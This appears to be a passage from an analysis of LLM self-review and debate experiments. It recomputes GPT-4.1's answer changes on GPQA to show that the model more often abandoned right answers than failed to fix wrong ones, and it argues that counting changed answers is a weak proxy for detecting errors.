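The rate of wrong replacements was highest for a weak model and for a strong model on very hard problems. Models also tend to change their answers on the problems they find hardest, so a high rate is expected and does not necessarily mean that the review lowered accuracy. In the AIME debates, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%, even though most of its changed answers were wrong. Many of those changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, which does not lower accuracy.

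Nilayam and colleagues state that models abandoned a right answer in fewer than 2% of the changes, which would mean that almost every change to a wrong answer replaced another wrong answer. Their figures for GPT-4.1's self-review on GPQA do not fit this. The model changed 126 answers, 43 of them from wrong to right. Yet its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, a net loss of about 12 answers out of 594. It must therefore have changed about 55 answers from right to wrong, which leaves only about 28 changes from one wrong answer to another.

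By this calculation, GPT-4.1 found the right answer in 43 of the 71 cases (61%) in which it changed a wrong one. Answers that the scoring software could not read might shift these counts by about a dozen, but the rate would still be above half. GPT-4.1's main problem in that test was doubting right answers too often, rather than failing to correct wrong ones.

Counting changed answers is therefore a poor substitute for counting explicit detections. RGB's correction rate should be higher than the success rate on these harder problems, because it covers facts the models mostly knew.
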